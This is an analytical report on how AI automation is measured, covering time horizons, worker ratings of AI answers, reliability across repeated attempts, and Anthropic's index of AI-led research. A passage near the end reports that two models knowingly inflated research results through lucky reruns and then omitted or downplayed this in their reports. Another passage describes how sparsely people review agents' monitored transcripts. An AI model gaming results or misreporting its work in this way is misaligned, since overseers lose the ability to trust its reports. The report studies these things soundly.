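| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These horizons are rough, because most problems in the benchmark take people similar amounts of time and METR had to extend the curves beyond its data. METR is confident that the tests make the horizons much too long, but it isn't confident about how fast the maintainers' horizons grew. If the curve with k = 1 applied, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would complete 39% of the mixed set with its 50-minute horizon and 17% with its 8-minute one. The gap between the shares is roughly twofold, while the gap between the horizons is sixfold.

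The agents had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a change after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with style and project conventions. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would usually require. All five models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may write code that maintainers accept more often.

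Tasks without a clear right answer are still difficult for newer models. Newsroom America reports that in the November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

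## The MIT survey: workers judging AI output on thousands of tasks

MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, asked workers to rate AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The survey covers many more kinds of work than the freelance, office and software tests. For leading models, the share of answers that workers judged usable without edits rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year between mid-2024 and late 2025. Models failed at long tasks only slightly more often than at short ones. This conflicts with METR's results on software and suggests that automation would spread more gradually.

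### From job descriptions to ratings

Mertens and colleagues published the current version of the study on 21 July 2026. They started with 18,786 O\*NET task descriptions and had GPT-4 judge which ones a language model could speed up by at least 10%. Of these, 11,768 (62.6%) passed the screen. Eloundou and colleagues had required a 50% time saving, so the MIT screen includes many more tasks that are only partly text.

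A task description such as "Train people in computer system use" is too vague to give to a model, so GPT-5 wrote specific cases for each task. Each case was about 150 words or less and included all the information needed to answer. One five-minute case requires three handwritten restaurant bills, with half-price appetisers and separate tax rates for food and alcohol. A week-long case requires a nine-month programme to train future supervisors on a budget of $150,000. GPT-5 also discarded cases that needed more than a text answer, lacked information or covered too little of the original task.

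The 41 models came out between June 2023 and August 2025. Five of them answered each case, all with the same prompt and a limit of 700 words. The raters were US workers recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform, with at least six months' experience in the occupation. That minimum is low compared with the 14 years that GDPval's experts averaged. The workers didn't know the answers came from AI. Each one rated all five answers to a case and estimated how long the work would take a person.

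Mertens and colleagues discarded and recollected about 43% of the initial data because workers had failed attention checks, rushed or given nearly identical ratings. The final data has 60,845 ratings covering 12,078 cases of 6,648 tasks.

### How good the answers were

Workers rated each answer on a nine-point scale, as they thought a manager would see it.

| Rating | Score | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
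| Not useful: needs substantial or complete rework | 1–3 | At most about 10% |
| Useful with major, moderate or minor edits | 4–6 | At least about 30% |
| Usable as is, minimally sufficient | 7 | 10.3% |
| Usable as is, average worker's quality | 8 | 22.7% |
| Usable as is, better than an average worker | 9 | 27.0% |

Summing the table's rows from the bottom shows that 49.7% of answers were at least average and 60% at least minimally sufficient. The shares for the two lowest bands are only bounds, derived from the paper's statement that the tenth-percentile score was 4. These bounds imply that at least three quarters of the answers that fell short of full automation were still useful after editing.

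The success rate ranged from 49.8% in legal jobs to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. Computing and mathematical jobs scored 55.6%, management 56.0% and office support 63.9%. The score for repair work covers only what a repairer might write, not the physical repairs. The averages also don't weight tasks by the hours people spend on them, so they don't measure shares of working time.

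The 60% figure includes old and small models. Thompson (2026) puts the figure for the most capable models at about two-thirds in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*. Thompson, who directs FutureTech and co-wrote the study, adds that firms still have to find out which work they can trust to AI and pay people to check it.

### Leading models from mid-2024 to late 2025

To measure progress, Mertens and colleagues chose three to ten leading models for each quarter. The second-quarter 2024 group was Claude Opus 3, GPT-4 and Qwen 2 72B, and the third-quarter 2025 group included GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. Averaging over a group reduces the effect of one model's lucky score on the trend.

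On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the success rate rose from about 60% to just over 70%. Across tasks that take from five minutes to 24 hours, the rate rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year, and the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. The odds of success grew by about half each year (a gain of 0.41 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.02), which is far too large a trend to be explained by chance.

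Failure here includes answers that needed only an edit, so the rate could have fallen because models gave fewer useless answers or because answers that once needed small edits now needed none. The paper compares newer and older models only at scores of 7, 8 and 9. It doesn't report how the rate of outright failure changed, although it must be possible to calculate this from the ratings.

Models from 2025 beat those from 2023 and 2024 by about 0.4 in log-odds at all three quality levels, not just for barely acceptable work.

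Mertens and colleagues also compared models that have more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) with smaller ones. They estimated a model's size if its developer keeps it secret. The table gives success rates calculated from the study's fitted curves.

| Comparison | Five-minute tasks | 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller to larger models | 65% to 74% | 50% to 55% |
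| 2023–24 models to 2025 models | 65% to 72% | 47% to 56% |

Larger models did better mainly on short tasks, while newer ones did better at every length. Both patterns remained when the researchers included size and release date in the same analysis. These patterns suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine shorter ones, which a larger model doesn't automatically get.

### Whether longer tasks fail more often

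Mertens and colleagues describe two ways automation could arrive. In a "crashing wave", models nearly always complete tasks below a certain length and nearly always fail longer ones. As models improve, that limit rises, and they quickly go from nearly always failing tasks just beyond it to nearly always completing them. In a "rising tide", length matters much less, and success rates improve gradually on short and long tasks alike.

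The difference depends on how fast success falls as tasks get longer. In the survey, the log-odds of success fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task length. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, they fell by 1.08. A model that completes 60% of one-hour tasks would complete 53% of ten-hour tasks if success fell at the survey's rate, and 34% if it fell at METR's.

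METR's slope is even steeper for individual models. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted a separate curve to METR's data for each model, and the results correspond to slopes of about −2.5 for o3 and −2.6 for GPT-5. The −1.08 slope is probably shallower because it combines strong and weak models in one curve. With GPT-5's slope, success would fall from 60% on one-hour tasks to 10% on ten-hour tasks.

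The Center for AI Safety concludes that time horizons don't suit the Remote Labor Index, because success on it doesn't fall as projects get longer. AI still can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. Yet current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours.

The freelance results are too sparse to measure a gentle slope. Claude Fable 5 passed 38 of 240 projects, and given how widely project lengths vary, the standard error of its slope would be about 0.3. A flat result is therefore strong evidence against a slope of −1.08 on this kind of work, but is compatible with the survey's −0.27.

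How long a task takes people is a good guide to its difficulty on METR's own tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task difficulty from models' results, found that the logarithm of human time accounts for 81% of the variation in difficulty across METR's three groups of tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried the same method on video understanding, human time was only weakly related to success.

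Length can also matter a lot among tasks of the same kind. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test environment for AI assistants, includes an experiment with eight models and 120 tasks in six families. The success rate fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest task in a family to the longest (95% interval: 29 to 58). The researchers measured length by the number of actions in a reference solution, so the result can't be used to calculate how quickly success falls as tasks take humans longer.

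Together, these results suggest that task length predicts failure well when tasks are similar and require many actions. In a varied set of tasks, other differences may matter more. This can't fully explain the survey, though, because its slope stays flat within occupations.

### Testing explanations for the flat slope

Mertens and colleagues ran several checks that might have closed the gap between −0.27 and −1.08.

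| Possible explanation | Check | Resulting slope |
|---|---|---|
| METR's data includes tasks lasting seconds | Remove the shortest tasks from METR's data | −0.99 |
| The survey combines many models | Adjust for the model and worker demographics | −0.25 |
| The survey combines many occupations | Adjust for the occupation and worker demographics | −0.17 |
| Some workers were careless | Keep only workers who passed every attention check | −0.27 |
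| Early workers saw the answers in a fixed order | Keep only workers who saw them in random order | −0.24 |

None of these explains much of the gap, and several adjustments make the survey's slope flatter. Most individual models' curves were also no steeper than the combined curve. Random ratings could flatten a curve too, but near 50% success, about three quarters of the ratings would have to be random to change the slope from −1.08 to −0.27.

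Errors in the workers' time estimates are harder to dismiss. If workers overestimate how long some short tasks take and underestimate some long ones, task length will seem to matter less than it does. Mertens and colleagues simulated such errors and found that the estimates would have to be off by a median factor of 5.5 to explain the gap, which they consider implausible.

That simulation probably overestimates the error needed, because it adds errors to the reported times as if they were correct. The reported times already contain the workers' errors, so the true times must vary less. Allowing for this, a median error of about a factor of 2.4 would be enough.

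Even that would mean three quarters of the variation in the logarithm of reported time was error, which seems unlikely when the cases range from restaurant bills to a nine-month training programme. If workers' estimates were typically off by a factor of 2.3, about the spread between the people METR timed, correcting for this error would steepen the slope to about −0.38. So timing errors probably explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

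Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task is a more important reason. METR's tasks mostly have a definite right answer, while in the survey many different answers could satisfy a manager. The subject of the work doesn't seem to be the reason, because computing and mathematical jobs had a slope of only −0.29.

The required output may matter more. METR's agents carry out a long series of actions, but in the survey a model writes at most 700 words, whether the task would take a person five minutes or a week. In one four-hour case, the assignment is a presentation of 10 to 12 slides. A worker may have estimated the time to do the whole job and then accepted a good outline of it.

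One example in the paper shows how this could happen. The task requires a training session on a new login system, with a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. The answer that the researchers present as good includes instructions for the trainer to share links to a guide and a quiz, but it contains neither, so someone would still have to write them.

Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should hurt long tasks most, which would make the slope steeper. They add that 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the limit rarely mattered. But they also instructed GPT-5 to write cases that someone could answer well in three pages or less. If workers expected only what fits in that space, the survey tested short versions of long tasks, which made the slope flatter. Asking models for the complete product on some of the longest tasks would help settle this.

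The slope may also be weak evidence of how errors build up during a task. In one possible account from Mertens and colleagues, a task is a chain of steps and the model fails at its first fatal mistake. A flat slope would then mean that longer tasks don't need many more steps that depend on each other. Their results don't rely on this account, and Zhao proves that a curve across different tasks can't establish how the risk of failure changes within a task.

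For example, suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy ones that a model always completes, and the rest are hard ones in which it has a 50% chance of failing each hour. It completes 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and just over 50% of eight-hour tasks. Its success rate hardly changes beyond that because almost all the tasks it still completes are easy ones, even though its chance of failing each hour on the hard ones stays the same.

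Zhao used repeated attempts at the same task to test METR's data and found no evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. In the older data, the risk seemed to rise for five leading models, although this depends on several assumptions and is less clear in the newer data. The survey data don't allow this test because each model answered each case only once.

### Why doubling times mislead here

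When the slope is shallow, a model's time horizon can grow a lot while its success rate hardly changes. At 50% success, doubling the horizon adds about 2 percentage points to the success rate if the slope is −0.27 and about 8 if it is −1.08.

If b is the size of the slope and d is the yearly gain in log-odds, the time it takes the horizon to double is

doubling time in months = 12 × 0.301 × b/d.

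The factor 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. For the survey's leading models, b is 0.308 and d is 0.411, so the doubling time is 2.7 months. METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, for models released since 2023, which makes progress in the survey look faster. But with METR's slope of −1.08 and the same yearly gain, the survey's doubling time would be 9.5 months.

A flat slope also makes the horizon depend heavily on the success rate chosen, so a single horizon gives a poor idea of what the models can do. According to the fitted curve, leading models in August 2025 succeeded 60% of the time on tasks of about 65 hours, 70% on tasks of two and a half hours, and 80% on tasks of less than three minutes.

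Whether models seem to be improving faster at the higher or the lower quality standard depends on the measure. The doubling time is shorter for work better than an average worker's (1.6 months) than for minimally sufficient work (2.7 months). But the failure rate takes longer to halve at the higher standard (3.2 to 4.5 years) than at the lower one (2.2 to 2.8 years), because it starts higher there and the same rate of gain in log-odds takes longer to halve it. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which at least shows how much more work the models complete.

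### How the estimates moved, and the projection to 2030

In March 2026, Mertens and colleagues released a preliminary version with just over 17,000 ratings. The larger data set changed some estimates more than others.

| Estimate | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope for a tenfold increase in length | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Yearly gain in success rate | 8–11 points | 7.9–10 points |
| Time for failures to halve | 2.4–3.2 years | 2.2–2.8 years |
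| Time for the horizon to double | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Projected success rate | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

The yearly gain barely changed, while the doubling time fell by more than a quarter. The extra ratings also weakened the main exception to the flat pattern, personal care jobs, whose slope went from −0.93 in March (485 ratings) to −0.39 in July (1,770 ratings). The estimate of leading models' mid-2024 success rate on tasks of three to four hours was less stable, moving from about 50% in March to about 57% on the July curve.

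The projection assumes that the log-odds of success keep rising by 0.41 a year and that the slope stays the same. By 2030, leading models would give minimally sufficient answers to 88–97% of tasks, depending on task length. The range would be 85–96% for answers that match an average worker's quality and 78–91% for answers that are better than average. For a task of median length, the success rate would rise from 56.6% in mid-2024 to about 93% at the start of 2030.

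If log-odds rise steadily, failures halve faster as they become rarer. At the current rate, the halving time would eventually shrink to about 1.7 years, much shorter than any seen in the survey so far. The projection's high success rates depend partly on this speedup. Mertens and colleagues got similar results with one other type of curve, but they caution that the curve's shape matters most when success rates are near 100%.

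They regard the projection as an upper bound, because computing costs, hardware limits and slower progress in algorithms could all reduce the yearly gain. If that gain halved after August 2025, the success rate on a median-length task would reach only about 84% by the start of 2030. But progress could also speed up, and the survey includes no models released after August 2025. On the freelance test, the best score gained about 2.0 in log-odds over the following year, nearly five times the survey's yearly gain, though better software may explain part of that.

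The highest possible acceptance rate may also be below 100%, because workers might reject some of a competent colleague's answers too. The survey didn't test this, since workers rated only AI answers. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human-written changes they saw. If workers in the survey would accept 90% of a good colleague's answers, a model could match that colleague without reaching the projected 97%.

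Even a 97% success rate would apply only to tasks in the form the survey used. The models didn't open files, use software or talk to colleagues, and the prompt gave them every fact they needed. For the four-hour presentation, it supplied the budget, the schedule, the known risks and two conflicting figures for how much of the project was complete. At a real company, someone would first have to find those figures and notice that they conflict.

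## Whether a task solved once is solved every time

An average success rate doesn't show which tasks a model gets right every time. A 60% average, like the one in the MIT survey, could come from a model that always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest, or from one with a 60% chance of solving each task. As with GDPval's win rates, an employer could hand over tasks without checking the results only in the first case. The survey can't distinguish the two cases because it didn't repeat its tasks. In tests that do, leading models are much closer to the first case, and newer models have more tasks that they solve on every attempt.

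### Three rates from the same attempts

Suppose a model has probability pᵢ of solving task i and makes k independent attempts at each of n tasks. Its expected results are

average success rate = (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n

solved at least once = 1 − [(1 − p₁)ᵏ + … + (1 − pₙ)ᵏ]/n

solved every time = (p₁ᵏ + … + pₙᵏ)/n.

The last of these is the all-attempts pass rate, which many papers write as pass^k. With five attempts, the two models look like this:

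| Model | Average | At least once | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 60% of tasks, never the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 99% | 8% |

The share of tasks a model solves on every attempt can't exceed its average success rate. For a given average, that share is lowest when the model is equally likely to solve every task. It also falls as the number of attempts grows. A model with a 99% chance of solving each task would solve 95% of them five times out of five, but only 37% of them a hundred times out of a hundred.

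### Spreadsheet questions asked five times

AA-AnalystAgent, a test from Artificial Analysis, uses the all-attempts rate as its main score. It has 80 private questions about real spreadsheets and documents, each with a single correct answer. IBTimes UK reports that in one question, the model must work out how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. Every model gets the same scaffold and five attempts at each question.

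The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' launch report, *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026), and its December leaderboard, *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*. The limits marked "at most" follow from the leaderboard's rankings. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra isn't in the top three by average, so its average is at most the third-place model's 70.5%.

| Model | Average | At least once | All five times |
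|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64% | 81% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | – | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | – | 54% |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 71.0% | 91.3% | at most 61.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | at most 70.5% | at most 85.0% | 62.5% |

GPT-5.5 got 50% of the questions right all five times. If it had a 66% chance on every question, it would do that on only 13% of them, so most of its successes are on questions it answers correctly every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is less consistent. It always solved 41% of the questions, sometimes solved 40% and never solved 19%. Claude Opus 5 had the same average but always solved 54%.

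The all-attempts rate rose by 12.5 percentage points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the average rose by at most about five. OpenAI's newer model therefore improved mainly by consistently solving questions that the older one solved only sometimes. With 80 questions, though, the 95% interval for the 12.5-point rise is about −3 to 28 points if the two results are independent. Both models answered the same questions, so comparing their results question by question would probably give a more precise estimate.

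Anthropic's models also improved. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eighth at launch, which puts its score between 41% and 49%, and Opus 5 ranked first with 54%.

Models can also go from never solving a task to always solving it within a few releases. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. This is only one task, so the change would have raised an average over many tasks only slightly.

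### The Princeton reliability study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the most detailed study of the subject, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They found that accuracy had risen steadily over 24 months while reliability had improved only a little.

The Princeton team used two existing tests, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 questions they took from GAIA require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the model talks to a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. The team also stopped its agents from looking up the GAIA answers online, as some had been doing.

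The study has twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency compares repeated runs of the same task. It covers the outcome, the actions the agent took and the resources it used.
- Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when something changes. The team made tools fail 20% of the time, renamed data fields and reworded the instructions.
- Predictability compares the agent's confidence in its answer, which it rates from 0 to 100 after finishing, with whether the answer was right.
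- Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm the violation could do. An AI judge decides both.

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare but disastrous errors.

Progress was uneven. Most agents already handled failing tools well, but some still did much worse when the team reworded the instructions. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. If a model succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, its average is correct, but a supervisor can't use its confidence to decide what to check. Recent models broke fewer rules, and incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation.

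GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.2 in τ-bench, as Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its counterpart *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show:

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Nearly two thirds of the gain in overall reliability came from predictability, and some of the gain in predictability follows automatically from higher accuracy. An agent that always claimed 100% confidence would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so its score would rise whenever it solved more tasks.

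### What the consistency score leaves out

The small rise in consistency seems to suggest that GPT-5.5 solves few additional tasks every time. That isn't so, because of how the study scores outcomes. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

A task's consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that an earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so figures from the preprint are too low.

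A model gets the same outcome consistency on a task whether it always fails or always solves it. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) both have an outcome consistency of 0.84. These figures imply that the least accurate agent solved at most about 8% of the tasks on every attempt, and the most accurate at least about 59%.

The τ-bench scores allow a more exact calculation. GPT-5.2's outcome consistency was 0.795 and GPT-5.5's was 0.829. Together with the accuracies, these match three runs of each task exactly, although the paper describes five. The 26 tasks then divide as follows:

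| Result over three runs | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Sometimes solved | 6 | 5 |
| Never solved | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |

The share of tasks solved every time rose from about half to about 70%, roughly as much as accuracy did. With 26 tasks, chance could explain a good part of the rise. Reasoning settings may matter too, since the team also ran GPT-5.2 at a medium setting, which this comparison leaves out.

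The score separates reliability from ability, as Rabanser and colleagues intended. A business may well care whether a model fails as consistently as it succeeds. But the study's finding that reliability lags behind accuracy doesn't show that the share of fully automated tasks also lags.

Consistency also depends heavily on the kind of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, where there are many more ways to look for an answer. According to Princeton's tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. Customer service with a fixed set of tools may therefore become safe to automate well before open-ended research does.

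### Retries and checks

A model that solves a task only sometimes can still be useful if someone can easily tell when it has succeeded, as with code that must pass a good set of tests. In such cases the at-least-once rate matters more than the all-attempts rate, and Inkling 2 Mini's 91.3% would be more useful than GPT-6.2 Astra's steadier results. Answers to analyst questions are rarely this easy to check. Artificial Analysis points out that people still have to check an answer that is right only by luck, and the agent was supposed to save them that work.

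Imperfect checks limit how much retrying can help. *Inference Scaling fLaws*, a separate paper from Princeton's *SAgE* project, covers this problem. Suppose a check passes every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, and the model tries again until an answer passes. If the model has a 60% chance of success per attempt, 94% of the answers that pass are correct. If it has a 20% chance, only 71% are. If it can't do the task at all, there is a 65% chance that at least one of its first ten wrong answers would pass.

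For questions with a single answer, a business could run the model five times and send a person only the questions where its answers differ. At GPT-5.5's cost of $1.15 an attempt, this would cost $5.75 a question, much less than an analyst's time. This check would have caught many of Gemini's errors, since Gemini's results were mixed on 40% of the questions.

A model can repeat the same mistake, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that an answer is right. Artificial Analysis classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models and found that in 57% of them the model had settled on a wrong interpretation early and kept to it. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that retries often produce the same wrong answer, and that models from rival developers fail the same tasks in the same way. Toloka sells data and testing to AI developers,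 so it has an interest in finding such problems. If the report is right, using one company's model to check another's would also catch fewer errors than if the models made mistakes independently.

A person can check the work instead, but the GDPval figures showed that review can use up most of the time saved. Urwin (2026), in *Your Job Is Still Safe From AI Agents — for Now*, cites a study by the software company Workday in which checking and correcting AI work cancelled out 37% of the time saved, which still left most of the benefit.

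### Human inconsistency

People are inconsistent too. GDPval's expert graders often disagreed, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written code changes they reviewed. It would be unfair to expect a model to succeed every time, since no employee does.

However, these results show how people judge work, not how reliably they do it. None of the tests gave people the same task several times, so a competent analyst's all-attempts rate on the 80 questions is unknown, though it would probably be well below 100%.

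Human errors may also be easier to manage. An employee who is unsure can ask a colleague, and one person's misunderstanding affects only that person's work. A company that uses one model for everything could make the same mistake with thousands of customers before anyone notices, though it could then correct the mistake everywhere at once.

### How reliable a model needs to be

The success rate that work requires depends on what an error costs. Suppose a check costs c and catches every error, and a missed error costs L. Skipping the check saves money if (1 − p) × L is less than c, so the model needs a success rate above

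1 − c/L.

The costs in these examples are made up. The last column gives the number of tasks of the same kind that the model would have to complete in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it meets the standard.

| Work | Cost of a check | Cost of a missed error | Success rate needed | Successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes for an internal meeting | $10 | $50 | 80% | 14 |
| A customer refund | $2 | $200 | 99% | 299 |
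| A figure in a company valuation | $50 | $50,000 | 99.9% | 2,995 |

There is little direct evidence about the success rates businesses require. Rabanser and colleagues note that AI coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable, because programmers review their work before using it. They argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when working alone. That seems right for an agent handling refunds, but too strict for one writing meeting notes. At the other extreme, they cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which no test of a few hundred tasks could come close to verifying.

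Five successes in five attempts are also weak evidence that a model will always solve a task. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of getting five out of five, and at 95% confidence, a perfect score rules out only true success rates below 55%. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful break-ins rule out only rates below about 78%.

The 50 questions that GPT-6.2 Astra always answered correctly were grouped together only because the model never failed them, so their 250 correct answers shouldn't be pooled and counted as 250 successes in a row. Artificial Analysis could properly test the model's reliability on these questions by running each one another 20 times. If all 1,000 new attempts succeeded, the model's average success rate on them would almost certainly be above 99.7%. At GPT-5.5's price, the runs would cost about $1,150.

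## What companies and workers hand over to AI in practice

Unlike tests on tasks that researchers choose, surveys and usage records measure what people actually hand over to AI. That depends not only on what the models can do but also on people's habits, the product they use and how much they trust it. People still check or correct much of the work they hand over. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, but Claude did none of that work fully autonomously. In ordinary conversations with Claude, the automated share rose during most of 2025 and then fell, even though the models kept improving.

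### AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three figures for the public to follow: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well AI agents are overseen, and how the company divides its computing power. For the first, Anthropic built an index from Slack messages and other internal work records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic's own models rated the work on a scale that Epoch AI had devised:

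| Level | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Looks things up or polishes text now and then | Works as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Does most of the work and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks | Directs closely, makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | Does most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
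| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

In August 2026, 26% of the work was at level 4 and more than 90% was at level 3 or above. No work was at level 5, so level 3 accounted for between 64% and 74%. A supervisor may approve some level 4 work exactly as delivered, which would count as full automation, but may also have corrected level 4 work several times along the way. The 26% is therefore an upper limit on the share that Claude fully automated.

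The rise was very fast. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March, close to the February figure. But the share of work above a cut-off can jump when many tasks are just below it. If the degree of automation varies between tasks along a bell curve of constant width, the August figures imply that the typical task moved up by slightly less than one level. Another move of that size would put about 85% of the work at level 4 or above.

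*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a similar extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and AI research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) Near-full automation doesn't follow from Claude leading the research. Even if all the work reached level 4, people would still supervise every task, and no work has reached level 5 so far, so there is no trend to extend.

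Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic concedes there is no standard method for this kind of index and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A rater that consistently scores too high would distort the index's level more than its trend. Changing the rater could distort both, as with exposure scores.

The records may also overstate AI's share of the work, because an agent leaves a written trace of nearly everything it does, while a researcher's thinking and conversations often leave none. AI's share can also grow without any new capabilities, because a company will do more of the kinds of work that AI makes cheaper. Suppose AI leads 10 of every 100 units of work, and the company then triples the AI-led work and keeps the rest the same. AI now leads 30 of 120 units, or 25%.

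Anthropic thinks other labs could produce the same measurement, with outsiders to validate it, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Some outside evidence already exists for Anthropic in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data and about 15 staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the speedup to AI.

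Staff told METR that AI helped mainly by assisting people and much less through fully autonomous contributions, which fits an index with most work at level 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He said METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

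People also don't watch much of the work they are said to "supervise". About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screened every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 decisions that month. Mint reports that a separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 a week reached a person. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, so people saw roughly one in every one to two million transcripts this way. The researchers who set the agents to work also see what the agents produce, but they probably judge the results and seldom follow the steps.

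### Epoch AI's task list and whole research projects

Epoch AI designed the scale for its own list of more than sixty AI research tasks. It made the list because O\*NET's descriptions are too vague for this purpose. One O\*NET task for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work into six stages. One stage, "Run", includes watching training runs for faults, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the public service stable.

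Its researchers rated each task from 0 to 5 themselves, and they call the ratings quite subjective. They split a task in two when AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times, and they divided work more finely where it needs research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method. Splitting tasks helps readers see what AI can't yet do, but it affects any share calculated from the list. If AI leads five of ten tasks and the researchers split one of the other five into three, AI's share falls from 50% to 42%.

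Epoch AI published the list in June 2026 and proposes to rate it again as AI improves. Repeated ratings would show a trend across kinds of task, while Anthropic's index tracks the work that one company does.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether models can do a whole research project. An agent must invent a method for the later stages of a model's training. Its method is compared with one from a recent paper the agent has never seen, which has a model learn from its own mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no access to the internet.

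GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how slowly its method trained. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, 15% of that gain would raise it to 51.5. Sol's gain seems to have come from copying methods it already had. Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by luck, and the transcripts show that they did so knowingly. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out of its report. A person would therefore have to check everything in such a report, which takes away much of the benefit of delegating the project.

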